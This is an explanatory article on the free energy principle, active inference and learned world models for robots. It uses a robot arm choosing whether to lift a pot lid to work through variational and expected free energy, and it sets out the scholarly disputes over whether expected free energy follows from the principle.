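# The free energy principle and world models as foundations for autonomous AI: what simulations and real robots have shown

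## What are the free energy principle and world models?

According to the free energy principle, whatever a living thing does, or anything else that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, can be described as keeping its sensory input predictable under an internal model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle in the 2000s. Researchers have since built on it a theory of agents called active inference, which they have used to control robots. In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts how the world, or a compressed description of it, changes when an agent acts. A machine can use it to try out actions before taking them. Advocates of each approach see it as a foundation for autonomous AI, meaning systems that perceive, plan and act without step-by-step human direction. Most tests so far have been in simulation, with a smaller number on physical robots.

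### The pot and the ball

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) studied how a robot acts when it cannot see everything. At Keio University in Japan, they set up a robot arm at a table with a dish, a pot with a lid, and a pan. The table also holds a blue ball, a red ball, or both, and a ball may be inside the pot. The arm has six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving, counting the gripper), and a single camera films it from the opposite side. When the blue ball is visible in the pan and the lid is on the pot, the camera image is the same whether or not the red ball is inside. Lifting the lid would show whether it is there, but would not bring either ball closer to where someone wants it.

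The hidden states of this scene are the positions of the balls, the lid and the arm's joints, which produce the camera images. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* uses "hidden" to mean that an agent can only infer these states from its observations. An observation here is one camera image, shrunk to 64 by 80 pixels. An action is a set of joint angles for the arm to move to. Before the lid comes off, the robot can only have a belief about where the red ball is, such as an even chance that it is in the pot.

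To form beliefs from images, the agent needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states produce its observations. For the table, the model would include facts such as that a closed pot looks the same full or empty, that an open pot with a red ball in it shows a red patch, and that taking off the lid doesn't move the ball. The agent can run the model forwards to predict an image from a guess about where the ball is, or backwards to infer the ball's likely position from an image.

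In this literature, surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's model, −log p(o), where o is the observation. The term does not refer to a feeling. If the model gives a one-half chance that a pot contains a red ball, and the agent opens the pot and sees one, the surprise is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the model had given a chance of one in a hundred, the surprise would be about 4.6, and if the model had been certain of a red ball, it would be zero.

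A policy is a rule or network that maps observations to actions. In active inference papers, including Fujii and Murata's, the word often means a sequence of actions instead, such as gripping the lid, raising it and setting it down. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. For example, if a designer sets the reward at 1 when the blue ball reaches the dish and at 0 otherwise, lifting the lid earns no reward. Even if the task were to fetch the red ball, the arm would learn to look into the pot only if looking led often enough to a later reward.

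### A principle, a theory of agents and an engineering method

The free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism can stay alive only within a narrow range of conditions. A fish on a riverbank, for example, has sensations that are improbable for a fish. To persist, an organism has to keep its surprise, a measure of how improbable its sensations are, low on average over time. It cannot compute surprise directly, because that would mean summing over every possible cause of what it senses. The principle therefore concerns variational free energy, which the organism can compute and which is never less than surprise. According to *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006), a system can lower its free energy by changing the beliefs it encodes, which amounts to perception, or by changing how it samples the environment, which amounts to action.

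Active inference applies the free energy principle to agents, whose perception, learning and action all reduce free energy. In *World models and predictive coding for cognitive and developmental robotics*, Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that is internally representing an apple when an orange comes into view. The agent can revise the representation or move its gaze until it finds an apple. To choose future actions, the agent scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy, which combines how well the outcomes match the agent's preferences with how much it would learn. Preferences play the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, but they are expressed as a probability distribution over observations. Fujii and Murata, for example, supply a goal image, such as one of the blue ball on the dish, and images close to it count as probable.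 Because the score also includes learning, opening the pot can be worthwhile just for what the agent would learn.

"Active inference" can also mean something narrower. *Resilience and active inference* distinguishes the general account of how particular systems realise the principle from a family of computer models, common in applied work, that represent the world as discrete states the agent cannot observe directly.

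A world model has a narrower role. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action, while the agent selects the actions (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, *Agentic World Modeling*, 2026). Some world models, such as those described in *DreamTest* (2026), also predict rewards and the end of the episode, so they can generate whole episodes without the real environment. A predicted sequence of future states is called an imagined rollout. A world model for the arm at the table would learn from recordings of the arm at work, then predict from the current image what the camera would show after a given movement. The word "world" is slightly misleading. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that it refers to the world from the robot's point of view, and compare it to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's *Umwelt*, an organism's surroundings as its own senses present them. In computer vision, "world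 model" often means a generator of video or 3D scenes.

An experiment can support the free energy principle, active inference and a world model to different degrees. The free energy principle describes systems that already exist and does not specify how to build a robot. Whether any observation could refute it is disputed. Active inference does specify a robot, at least in outline, so researchers can write down the generative model and the preferences, build the agent and compare it with a rival. A world model is a component that needs a planner or a policy to produce actions. Using one implies no claim about brains or organisms, and engineers can use one in ordinary reinforcement learning without the free energy principle. Fujii and Murata use a learned world model as the generative model of an active inference agent. If their robot arm opens a pot, that is evidence that this combination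 works in that setup. It is weaker evidence for active inference in general, since another design might also open the pot, and it barely affects the case for the free energy principle.

### From Helmholtz to the present

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894). He held that sensations are signs of objects and need not resemble them, and that people learn to work out the objects from the signs by what he called unconscious inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example. A person who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain of sand under each thinks there are two grains. If the fingers are pressed together around a single grain, the sensations of touch may be the same, but the person thinks there is one grain because they know where their fingers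 are.

Helmholtz also introduced the free energy of thermodynamics, but he never connected it to perception. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel were the first to do so, in a neural network model of perception called the Helmholtz machine.

The idea of a world model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it compare alternatives before acting. Craik gave the example of an engineer, who can work out that a bridge design will bear a train without building the bridge. The model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, but it reproduced the feature of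 the tide that mattered, the height of the water from moment to moment.

Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. It reports that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models and declared that "the world is its own best model". In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber instead proposed pairing a network that learns to predict the environment with a controller that learns to act.

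Friston's papers developed separately, in neuroscience. A year after the 2006 article, *Free-energy and the brain* (Friston and Stephan, 2007) presented the argument in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, including the claim that a system's state and structure encode a probabilistic model of its environment. By 2010, Friston was describing the principle as a possible common basis for several existing theories of the brain.

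In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) revived the 1990 design with modern networks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this revival as the pattern for later work. Their agent has a vision network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a memory network that predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and a very small controller that picks the action. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely on the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the actual environment. That environment was the video game VizDoom, so the experiment did not involve a physical robot.

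World models drew renewed attention in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila all believed them essential for AI that is smart, scientific and safe. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left to build them at a startup, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a model that responds to mismatches while it plans, for instance when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

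### Simulators, and open and closed loops

A robot simulator is a program that simulates a robot and its surroundings. It stores a full description of a scene, including the position of every object and the angle of every joint, and computes the next moment from the current one and the robot's action, mostly using the equations of mechanics. Ha and Schmidhuber give the loop that an agent runs in a simulated environment. A reset command starts an episode and returns the first observation. The agent then picks an action, and a step command carries it out and returns a new observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The agent keeps picking actions until the episode ends.

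Simulators and world models both predict what an action leads to, but people write a simulator's rules, whereas a world model learns its rules from data. A simulator of the table would also store the position of the red ball under the lid, and the agent may receive that position unless the programmer withholds it. Researchers call such facts privileged information because a physical robot would have to sense or infer them.

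Most research starts in simulation because it offers the advantages Craik saw in models, "cheapness, speed, and convenience". Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 episodes of random driving in a car-racing game before they trained anything. Collecting 10,000 attempts at Fujii and Murata's pot task, at 20 seconds each, would occupy the robot arm for about 56 hours, and someone would have to put the lid and balls back every time. Random movement on a real table also breaks things. A simulator avoids this damage and can run many copies of the scene at once. Taniguchi and colleagues observed in 2023 that studies of world models tended to stay within simulation or rely on a model that had finished training beforehand.

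Craik also recognized that a working model differs from what it imitates, and so is "bound somewhere to break down". In robotics, the result is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and on a physical robot. Some researchers therefore test the same task in both settings. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) describes an arm pushing a ball over a tilted table, in simulation and with a real arm that has seven degrees of freedom. Fujii and Murata ran their main experiments on a real arm and added a simulated benchmark, CALVIN, which includes a drawer, a slider and lights to switch.

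Tests also differ in whether an agent acts on the predictions. An open-loop test scores predictions without executing any action based on them. For example, one could record a person steering the arm as it lifts the lid, give a world model the first image and the recorded joint angles, and measure how closely the predicted images match the filmed ones. In a closed-loop test, the agent acts, the environment responds, and the score measures success at the task. If the gripper slips off the lid, the next image shows a closed pot and the agent has to respond to that, whereas the recording would still go on to show the open pot. An error of a few millimetres may barely change an image score but still determine whether the gripper reaches the lid.

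Chu and colleagues trace some of the confusion about world models to this difference. A vision researcher may judge a model by how faithful its images look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance at a task, so both can report strong progress even though their results aren't comparable. Either kind of test can use a simulator or a real robot, but when a model is scored open-loop on video of a real arm, no arm moves in response to its predictions.

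Control engineers also call a movement "open-loop" when it follows a fixed list of commands without checking the result along the way. Fujii and Murata's arm carries out its chosen sequence of fifty steps in roughly this way. Their test is still closed-loop, because the arm physically moves and the score depends on where the ball or the lid ends up.

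## How does an agent perceive, learn and act by minimising free energy?

In Fujii and Murata's tabletop setup, an active inference agent would minimise variational free energy to infer what a closed pot contains, correct its model and move the arm's joints. To choose between future actions, it would instead compare their expected free energy. Researchers disagree about whether this second quantity follows from the free energy principle.

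### Perception

Let s stand for the hidden state, such as whether the red ball is in the pot, and o for the observation. The generative model supplies a prior p(s), which is how probable each state was before the observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), which is how probable the observation is in each state. The agent also holds a belief q(s), a probability distribution over states that it can adjust. The variational free energy of that belief is

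F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

E_q is an average weighted by the belief q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(s). It measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Researchers call this divergence the complexity, because it grows as the agent departs from what it believed before. They call the average log likelihood the accuracy. An agent with low free energy therefore accounts for its observation well without changing its beliefs more than necessary.

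To see why free energy is never below surprise, write the divergence out and collect everything under one average:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s) − ln p(o|s)]

The product p(s)p(o|s) is the joint probability of state and observation, which also equals p(s|o)p(o). The factor p(s|o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes after the observation. Substituting gives

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

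The term −ln p(o) is the surprise, which does not depend on the agent's belief. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy is at least as large as surprise, and the two are equal only when the belief is the exact posterior.

Suppose the lid sits slightly askew and the camera catches a patch of red at the gap. The agent's prior is 0.5 that the ball is inside. A red patch has probability 0.8 if the ball is there and 0.2 if it isn't, since the pot might be reflecting something else. If the agent ignores the glimpse and keeps (0.5, 0.5) as its belief, complexity is zero and

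F = −0.5 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.2 = 0.916 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of (0.8, 0.2). At that belief complexity is 0.193, the average of −ln p(o|s) is 0.500, and F is 0.693. The probability of a red patch under the model is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, which is also 0.693.

The agent can reach the posterior without using Bayes' rule, by adjusting its belief in whichever direction lowers F. Raising its belief that the ball is inside to 0.6 and then 0.7 lowers F to 0.798 and then 0.721, but a belief of 0.9 overshoots the posterior, and F rises to 0.730. Certainty that the ball is inside gives an F of 0.916, the same as ignoring the glimpse. Certainty fits the red patch best, but its complexity is 0.693.

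With two states, an agent can easily compute the surprise directly, but free energy becomes useful when there are many. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) considers a small model with 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values, for which computing the surprise means adding up 10^80 terms. Free energy needs only averages under q, and the designer can choose a form for q, such as a bell curve, that makes those averages easy to compute. If the true posterior does not have that form, F stays above the surprise however long the agent adjusts its belief. De Vries sees an advantage in this for robots. The excess measures how far q is from the true posterior, so a cruder model that a robot can use well may have a lower free energy than a better model that it can only use badly.

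### Learning

In the pot example, perception cannot take F below 0.693, the surprise of a red patch under the agent's model. Learning can lower this limit by changing the model. If experience teaches the agent that the pot holds a ball nine times in ten, the probability of a red patch rises to 0.74 and its surprise falls to 0.30. The agent is still minimising F, but it now adjusts the model's probabilities as well as its belief about the current state.

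When states and observations come from short lists, learning amounts to counting. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) sets out the procedure. The agent counts how often each observation has accompanied each state, and divides counts to get probabilities. Since it can't see the states, it shares each new observation among them in proportion to its belief. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of ten glimpses with a ball in the pot, eight of them red, and ten without a ball, two of them red. After the new red patch and the belief (0.8, 0.2), it adds 0.8 of a red glimpse to the "ball" record and 0.2 to the "no ball" record. The likelihood of red becomes 8.8/10.8, or 0.815, with a ball and 2.2/10.2, or 0.216, without one. The agent then recomputes its beliefs about past states with the new likelihoods, updates the counts again, and repeats both steps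 until the beliefs and counts stop changing. If it lifts the lid and finds the ball, the whole glimpse goes to the "ball" record. Because the agent learns from its own beliefs, a badly wrong starting model will lead it to assign observations to the wrong states, and the counts will partly confirm the mistake.

The agent also has to learn how its actions change states. Some versions of the theory assume that it does not know which actions it has taken, which makes this learning harder. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents, which infer their past actions from what they observed, with agents that keep a record of them. In two grid navigation tasks, the agents without a record performed comparably to those with one.

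Counting doesn't work for camera images because there are too many possible images to list. Engineers instead use neural networks for the likelihood and the state changes, and adjust the network weights to reduce the same F. According to *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021), this lets an agent handle much larger problems, but convergence is no longer guaranteed and the model is harder to interpret.

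### Moving a joint

An agent can also lower free energy by acting to change what it observes. In the continuous-time form of active inference, which engineers have used for robot arms, the agent continuously adjusts its motor torques to move its sensor readings towards its predictions, rather than choosing from a list of actions. To reach a target position, it therefore has to predict that it will be there.

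Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning*, work through the equations for a robot arm. For one joint, o is the measured angle and μ is the angle the agent believes it has. They assume that all the uncertainties are bell curves, which reduces the free energy F to a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by a precision (the inverse of a variance, so a measure of confidence), plus terms that depend only on the precisions. One error is the difference between the measured and believed angles, o − μ, and another is the equivalent difference for velocity. A further error comes from the agent's model of its own movement, in which the joint moves towards a target angle μ_d at a speed of (μ_d − μ)/τ. The smaller the time constant τ, the sooner the agent expects to arrive.

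The belief follows the slope of F downhill, so the reading and the target both pull on it. Take a joint at 10 degrees with a target of 30 degrees and equal precisions, and for simplicity hold the believed velocity at zero. With τ = 1 the belief settles halfway, at 20 degrees. With τ = 0.1 it settles at 29.8, and with τ = 10 at 10.2. The belief is inaccurate by design, and the torque a then works to make it true:

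da/dt = −κ[Π_o(o − μ) + Π_v(v − μ_v)]

Here v is the measured velocity, μ_v is the believed velocity, Π_o and Π_v are the precisions of the angle and velocity sensors, and κ sets the overall strength. As the joint turns, the angle reading and the believed angle rise together, and the errors vanish when both reach 30 degrees.

This is a close relative of the PID controller, a standard method in industry. A PID controller takes the error e between target and reading and computes the torque as a sum of three parts, proportional to the error itself (P), to its accumulated total over time (I) and to its rate of change (D). Baioumy and colleagues show that as τ goes to zero the belief locks onto the target, so that o − μ becomes −e, and the law above turns into

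da/dt = κΠ_o e + κΠ_v de/dt

Integrating this over time gives a = κΠ_v e + κΠ_o ∫e dt, which is a PI controller. The velocity sensor's precision sets the P gain and the angle sensor's precision sets the I gain. If the agent tracks one more order of motion, a D term appears, making it a PID controller. At the opposite extreme, as τ grows without limit, the target stops influencing the belief, and the agent becomes a filter that only estimates where the joint is.

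In active inference terms, an engineer who tunes the gains of a PI controller is choosing how much to trust the sensors. An agent could tune itself by learning the precisions. Baioumy and colleagues found that the learned precisions don't necessarily settle when the joint reaches its target, and proposed adjusting τ instead. In a simulated mass on a spring, a small τ kept the belief close to the target while the mass was still far away, which made the control so aggressive that the mass overshot and oscillated.

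The approach has drawbacks that PID control does not. Engineers normally estimate a robot's position and decide how to move it in separate steps, so they can tune each step alone. In the active inference controller, the target distorts the position estimate, and a slight change to the estimator can make the whole controller unstable. The torque law also contains no information about the arm's weight or mechanics, so the controller reacts to errors and does not plan. PID control handles unmodelled loads in the same way, so a robot arm that reaches its target with active inference gives little evidence for the wider theory unless it outperforms a well-tuned PID controller.

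### Choosing between future actions

The continuous scheme follows the target in front of it. It would never take the lid off a pot in order to find out what to do next. For that, an agent has to compare courses of action by consequences that lie some way ahead, and it cannot use F directly, since F depends on an observation that hasn't happened yet. Active inference agents instead average over the observations they predict. For an action sequence π, the expected free energy is

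G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[KL[q(s|o) || q(s|π)]]

The distribution p̃(o) represents the agent's preferences, so the first average is large when the agent predicts outcomes it does not prefer. The second average is the information gain, the expected distance between the agent's belief before the observation, q(s|π), and its belief after it, q(s|o). Agents favour sequences with a low G.

Suppose the robot's only preference is to have the blue ball on the dish, and it plans one step ahead. Moving the ball succeeds with probability 0.7 and gives the robot no information about the pot. Opening the lid is certain to leave the ball off the dish for now, but it resolves a 50/50 uncertainty about the pot, which gains the robot ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. The table gives the scores for a robot with strong preferences (0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure) and for one with weak preferences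 (0.55 and 0.45).

| Preferences | Action | Expected −ln preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Move the ball | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Open the lid | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | Move the ball | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | Open the lid | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The robot with strong preferences moves the ball, because failing carries a penalty of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, which the information gained does not offset. The robot with weak preferences opens the lid. Once that has settled the question, opening the lid again would provide no information, so that action's score would rise to 0.80 and the robot would move the ball. The robot thus switches from exploring to pursuing its goal without a timetable. Many agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−G) instead of always taking the one with the lowest score. The first robot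 would then move the ball about 70% of the time, and the second would open the lid about 63% of the time.

In the pot example, this balance depends on a number the designer picks, the preference for success. The agent's behaviour switches when that number is about 0.73, and the theory doesn't specify whether a robot should be above or below it. Advocates present the balance as an advantage over reinforcement learning methods that add an exploration bonus to the reward by hand, but for a designed agent, the sharpness of the preferences has much the same effect as the size of a bonus.

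G has more than one form. A common one defines preferences over states instead of observations and sums two terms, the risk that predicted states will differ from preferred ones and the ambiguity of observations that are noisy even when the state is known. Some versions also subtract a novelty term, the expected gain in knowledge about the model itself. With this term, a robot might try an unfamiliar lid just to learn how such lids come off.

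### Too many sequences

The pot example has two actions and one step. With four possible movements at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps, about a million of ten and about a trillion of twenty. The agent has to average over possible observations for every sequence. Lanillos and colleagues note that this exponential growth confined the direct method to simple tasks such as a T-shaped maze.

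One remedy is tree search, which extends only the sequences that look promising. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, describe an agent from 2020 that speeds this up with a "habit" network, which learns from the search's past choices which actions to try first. A learned value function can shorten the search further. The G of a sequence is the sum of the G of its steps, so it equals the next step's G plus the G of everything after it. A network can learn to estimate that remainder, so the agent needs to look only a little way ahead. Value learning in reinforcement learning uses the same decomposition.

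Abstract actions reduce the number of choices an agent has to consider. An agent can treat "keep pushing left for a while" as one action and train its model to predict the result in a single step. Fujii and Murata's arm benefits in the same way from its fifty-step sequences. In 2025, Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues built an agent that does not search when it acts. Its model takes a whole policy network as input and predicts where that network would lead over the full horizon, and training adjusts the network to lower the predicted G. They tested the agent in a simulated industrial setting where actions take effect after a delay.

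A fixed sequence has another fault that more computing power can't remove. The agent opens the pot so that it can act on what is inside, but a sequence written in advance can't make later actions depend on what the agent observes. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated maze. The agent can visit a cue that reveals which of two goals is correct, but it then lands in a random place, so the right next move depends on where it lands. It can also settle for a safe exit worth a third of the full reward. Over 200 episodes, an agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in 66% of them and reached the correct goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference, a tree search that takes into account what the agent would believe after each possible observation, visited the cue every time and succeeded in 94%.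 Nuijten and colleagues' own method, which works out an action for each possible state, succeeded in all 200.

### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently objected that if agents act to keep surprise low, people should all find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes his conclusion: "There's more to life than that." For the robot at the table, the equivalent of the dark room would be turning its camera to a blank wall.

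The standard reply is that the objection confuses two meanings of surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves from how improbable they are under that agent's model. A dark room is perfectly predictable, but a human being's model includes being fed and watered, so weeks in a dark room are very improbable under that model. This varies between animals, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows that a bat might expect to be in a dark room. The robot also does badly by staring at the wall, which neither gets the ball to the dish nor teaches the robot anything. The expected free energy of staring is 2.30 with strong preferences and 0.80 with weak ones, the worst of the available actions in both cases.

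The reply works only because the preferences already favour the right behaviour. A robot whose preferences favoured blank images would keep facing the wall, and its free energy would be low. Sun and Firestone (2020) made a similar objection to predictive processing, the closely related view that all brain function works by reducing prediction error. They argued that exploring may reduce error in the long run, but that people also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and seek out surprise for its own sake, and not all of this is useful exploration.

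Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that goals are predictions the brain holds with high precision. Some, such as those about blood sugar, are innate. Others gain their precision through habit or from parents and peers. These predictions have no fixed ranking, so the account can allow for hunger strikers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarised this as a bias towards optimism, in which people predict that they will be full, find that they are hungry, and eat to make the prediction true. Klein objected in a letter that many theories could produce the right behaviour, and that a theory of the brain must also get the mechanism right, within the brain's limits of space, speed and energy.

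The objection therefore does not prove that the principle is absurd, but it leaves open where an agent's preferences come from. This is not a problem for a robot, because its designer writes them. Explaining why an animal leaves the room requires explaining why it has its preferences, and calling them predictions does not do that.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) gave a different reply in their letter *Curious Inferences*. They argued that agents which minimise expected free energy (G) are curious, and that curiosity leads them out of dark rooms. Their argument depends on where the information gain in G comes from, which three of the four authors examined in another paper that year.

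### Does expected free energy follow from the principle?

The usual justification is an argument by consistency. If an organism minimises free energy, the only belief about its own future actions that fits is that it will go on minimising free energy. The future is uncertain, so it must minimise the free energy that it expects. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that reasoning as far as it goes and ask whether G is the quantity it leads to. They first construct what they regard as the natural extension of F, the free energy of the future (FEF), and set the two side by side:

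FEF = E_q[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

FEF and G differ only in that FEF contains the belief after the observation, as F does, while G contains the belief before it. This makes G equal to FEF minus the information gain. In the pot example with weak preferences, FEF is 0.80 for opening the lid and 0.66 for moving the ball, so a robot that minimises FEF leaves the pot shut. If the model is split into a likelihood and a prior, as in the definition of F, the information gain appears in FEF with a plus sign, as a complexity penalty, which gives the agent a reason to avoid learning. On this account, exploration comes from the way G is defined, not from extending free energy into the future.

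The second problem they raise is that G usually lies below the surprise expected under the agent's preferences. The principle concerns surprise, and F is useful because it is an upper bound on surprise, so lowering F limits how large surprise can be. FEF is likewise an upper bound on the expected surprise, but G usually is not. Opening the lid has an expected surprise of 0.80 and a G of 0.11, and lowering G further would widen the gap.

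Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, taken over states and observations together. It keeps the information gain and reduces to F when the observation is already known, so an agent could use it both to perceive and to plan. They suggest it as a near drop-in substitute for G, but the two can lead to different choices because the new quantity also favours actions whose outcomes are uncertain even when the state is known. If the 0.7 chance of moving the ball successfully counts as uncertainty of that kind, moving the ball scores 0.05 and opening the lid scores 0.11, so the weak-preference robot moves the ball.

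Kenny reaches a similar conclusion from the algebra. He shows that the usual formula for expected free energy, G, is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and that deriving it takes two approximations. One assumes that a future observation will not change the agent's belief about the state. Together, they make states and observations statistically independent, so an observation carries no information and the information gain that G is supposed to measure is zero. Without the approximations, Kenny obtains a quantity that differs only by an entropy term from a divergence between the agent's predictions and its model. He proposes using that divergence for both perception and action, and concludes that active inference needs neither expected free energy nor the free energy principle.

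Since 2025 a group around de Vries in Eindhoven has tried to repair the link by changing the model and leaving the objective alone. Besides preferences, they give the agent "epistemic priors". Written without their normalising constants, two of these are

p̃(π) = exp(H[q(s|π)]) and p̃(s) = exp(−H[q(o|s)]),

where H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The agent thereby starts out favouring actions that keep several future states open, and states whose observations are precise. Another prior favours observations that teach it about the model's parameters. The 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* names the result the Expected Free Energy theorem: with these priors, ordinary variational free energy works out to the expected value of G plus a complexity cost for departing from the model's predictions. De Vries concludes that choosing actions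 by G "does not introduce a new principle".

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) expresses the drive to explore as an entropy term in the objective. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, prove that the epistemic priors aren't enough for planning and that the agent also needs a planning correction. Without it, inference that assumes the goal will be reached tends to be optimistic, treating lucky outcomes as if the agent could bring them about. In three grid worlds, agents with both the priors and the correction outperformed agents lacking either. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning their model by adding epistemic priors for the model's unknown parameters.

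The theorem holds and shows that curiosity can be written as inference, but it moves the disputed step into the priors. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts, whereas the epistemic priors contain q, the belief the agent is optimising, so they change as it plans. They also have the form needed to produce G. Millidge and colleagues' question therefore becomes why a system that merely persists should have those priors. De Vries offers an answer from physics. In a large agent made of many smaller ones, fast fluctuations average out and the agent's responses become nearly deterministic. The remaining uncertainty is then about the world, and G describes acting to reduce it. This argument depends on several assumptions about how the parts interact, and the paper reports no experiments.

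Nuijten and colleagues showed in simulations how much the epistemic priors matter. They compared three agents, all of which minimised a form of variational free energy, over 200 episodes in a T-shaped maze. A reward lay in the left or right arm, and a cue in a side location revealed which. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. The two without them never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes, no better than guessing. In a larger grid world, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, epistemic priors gave no advantage over the planning correction alone, because the key and the door came into view as the agent moved around. The agent with epistemic priors and the one with only the planning correction both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, while the agent with neither succeeded in 4%.

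## What does the free energy principle claim about living things, and can it be tested?

The free energy principle is about things that nobody programmed, such as cells, brains and whole animals, unlike robots that engineers build to minimise free energy. It holds that a theorist can describe anything that persists and stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising variational free energy, and can therefore interpret its internal states as beliefs about those surroundings. Experiments cannot refute this claim because it is mathematical, but they can show whether a particular living thing meets the conditions the mathematics requires, and they can test the specific models that researchers build with it.

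### From persistence to inference

Biologists usually ask what things must do in order to exist. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, reverse the question and ask what things must do, given that they exist. Their argument starts with a general equation for change. Let x be the complete state of an organism and its surroundings. Then

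dx/dt = f(x) + ω

where f(x) is the flow, the direction and speed at which x tends to move from where it is now, and ω is random fluctuation. On its own, the fluctuation would scatter the system over more and more states. If the organism is to persist, the flow must undo the scattering, so that the system keeps coming back to a characteristic range of states and spends a stable share of its time in each. Those shares make up the steady-state distribution, p(x). Living things need a constant supply of energy to maintain theirs, so physicists speak of a nonequilibrium steady state.

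A theorist can then work backwards and write the flow in terms of the distribution it produces. In the simplest case,

f(x) = −Γ∇S(x) + Q∇S(x), where S(x) = −ln p(x)

S(x) is the surprise of a state, which is high for states the system rarely visits, and ∇S points in the direction where surprise rises fastest. The term with Γ, the strength of the fluctuations, moves the system towards lower surprise, and so towards its usual states. The term with Q moves it among equally probable states, as in a heartbeat or a daily rhythm.

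Suppose body temperature is the only variable, with a mean of 37 degrees, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a Γ of 0.125 square degrees per hour. At 38 degrees the surprise is 2 nats above its minimum, and the formula gives a pull of half a degree per hour back towards 37. The body behaves as if it were trying to reduce its surprise. But the formula adds nothing to the physiology, because the surprise is calculated from the distribution of temperatures that the pull itself produced. The same description would fit a room with a thermostat.

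The next step separates the organism from its surroundings. In his monograph, Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, attempts what he jokingly calls a theory of every "thing". For a thing to exist, he assumes, it must have internal states that are statistically separable from the external states around it. The variables that separate them are its Markov blanket. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

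p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

so that for anyone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives vision as an example. The position of an object is an external state, the light falling on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not influence. In a single cell, the membrane would be sensory and the protein filaments that move it would be active. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), anything with both a nonequilibrium steady state and a Markov blanket counts as a system to which the principle applies.

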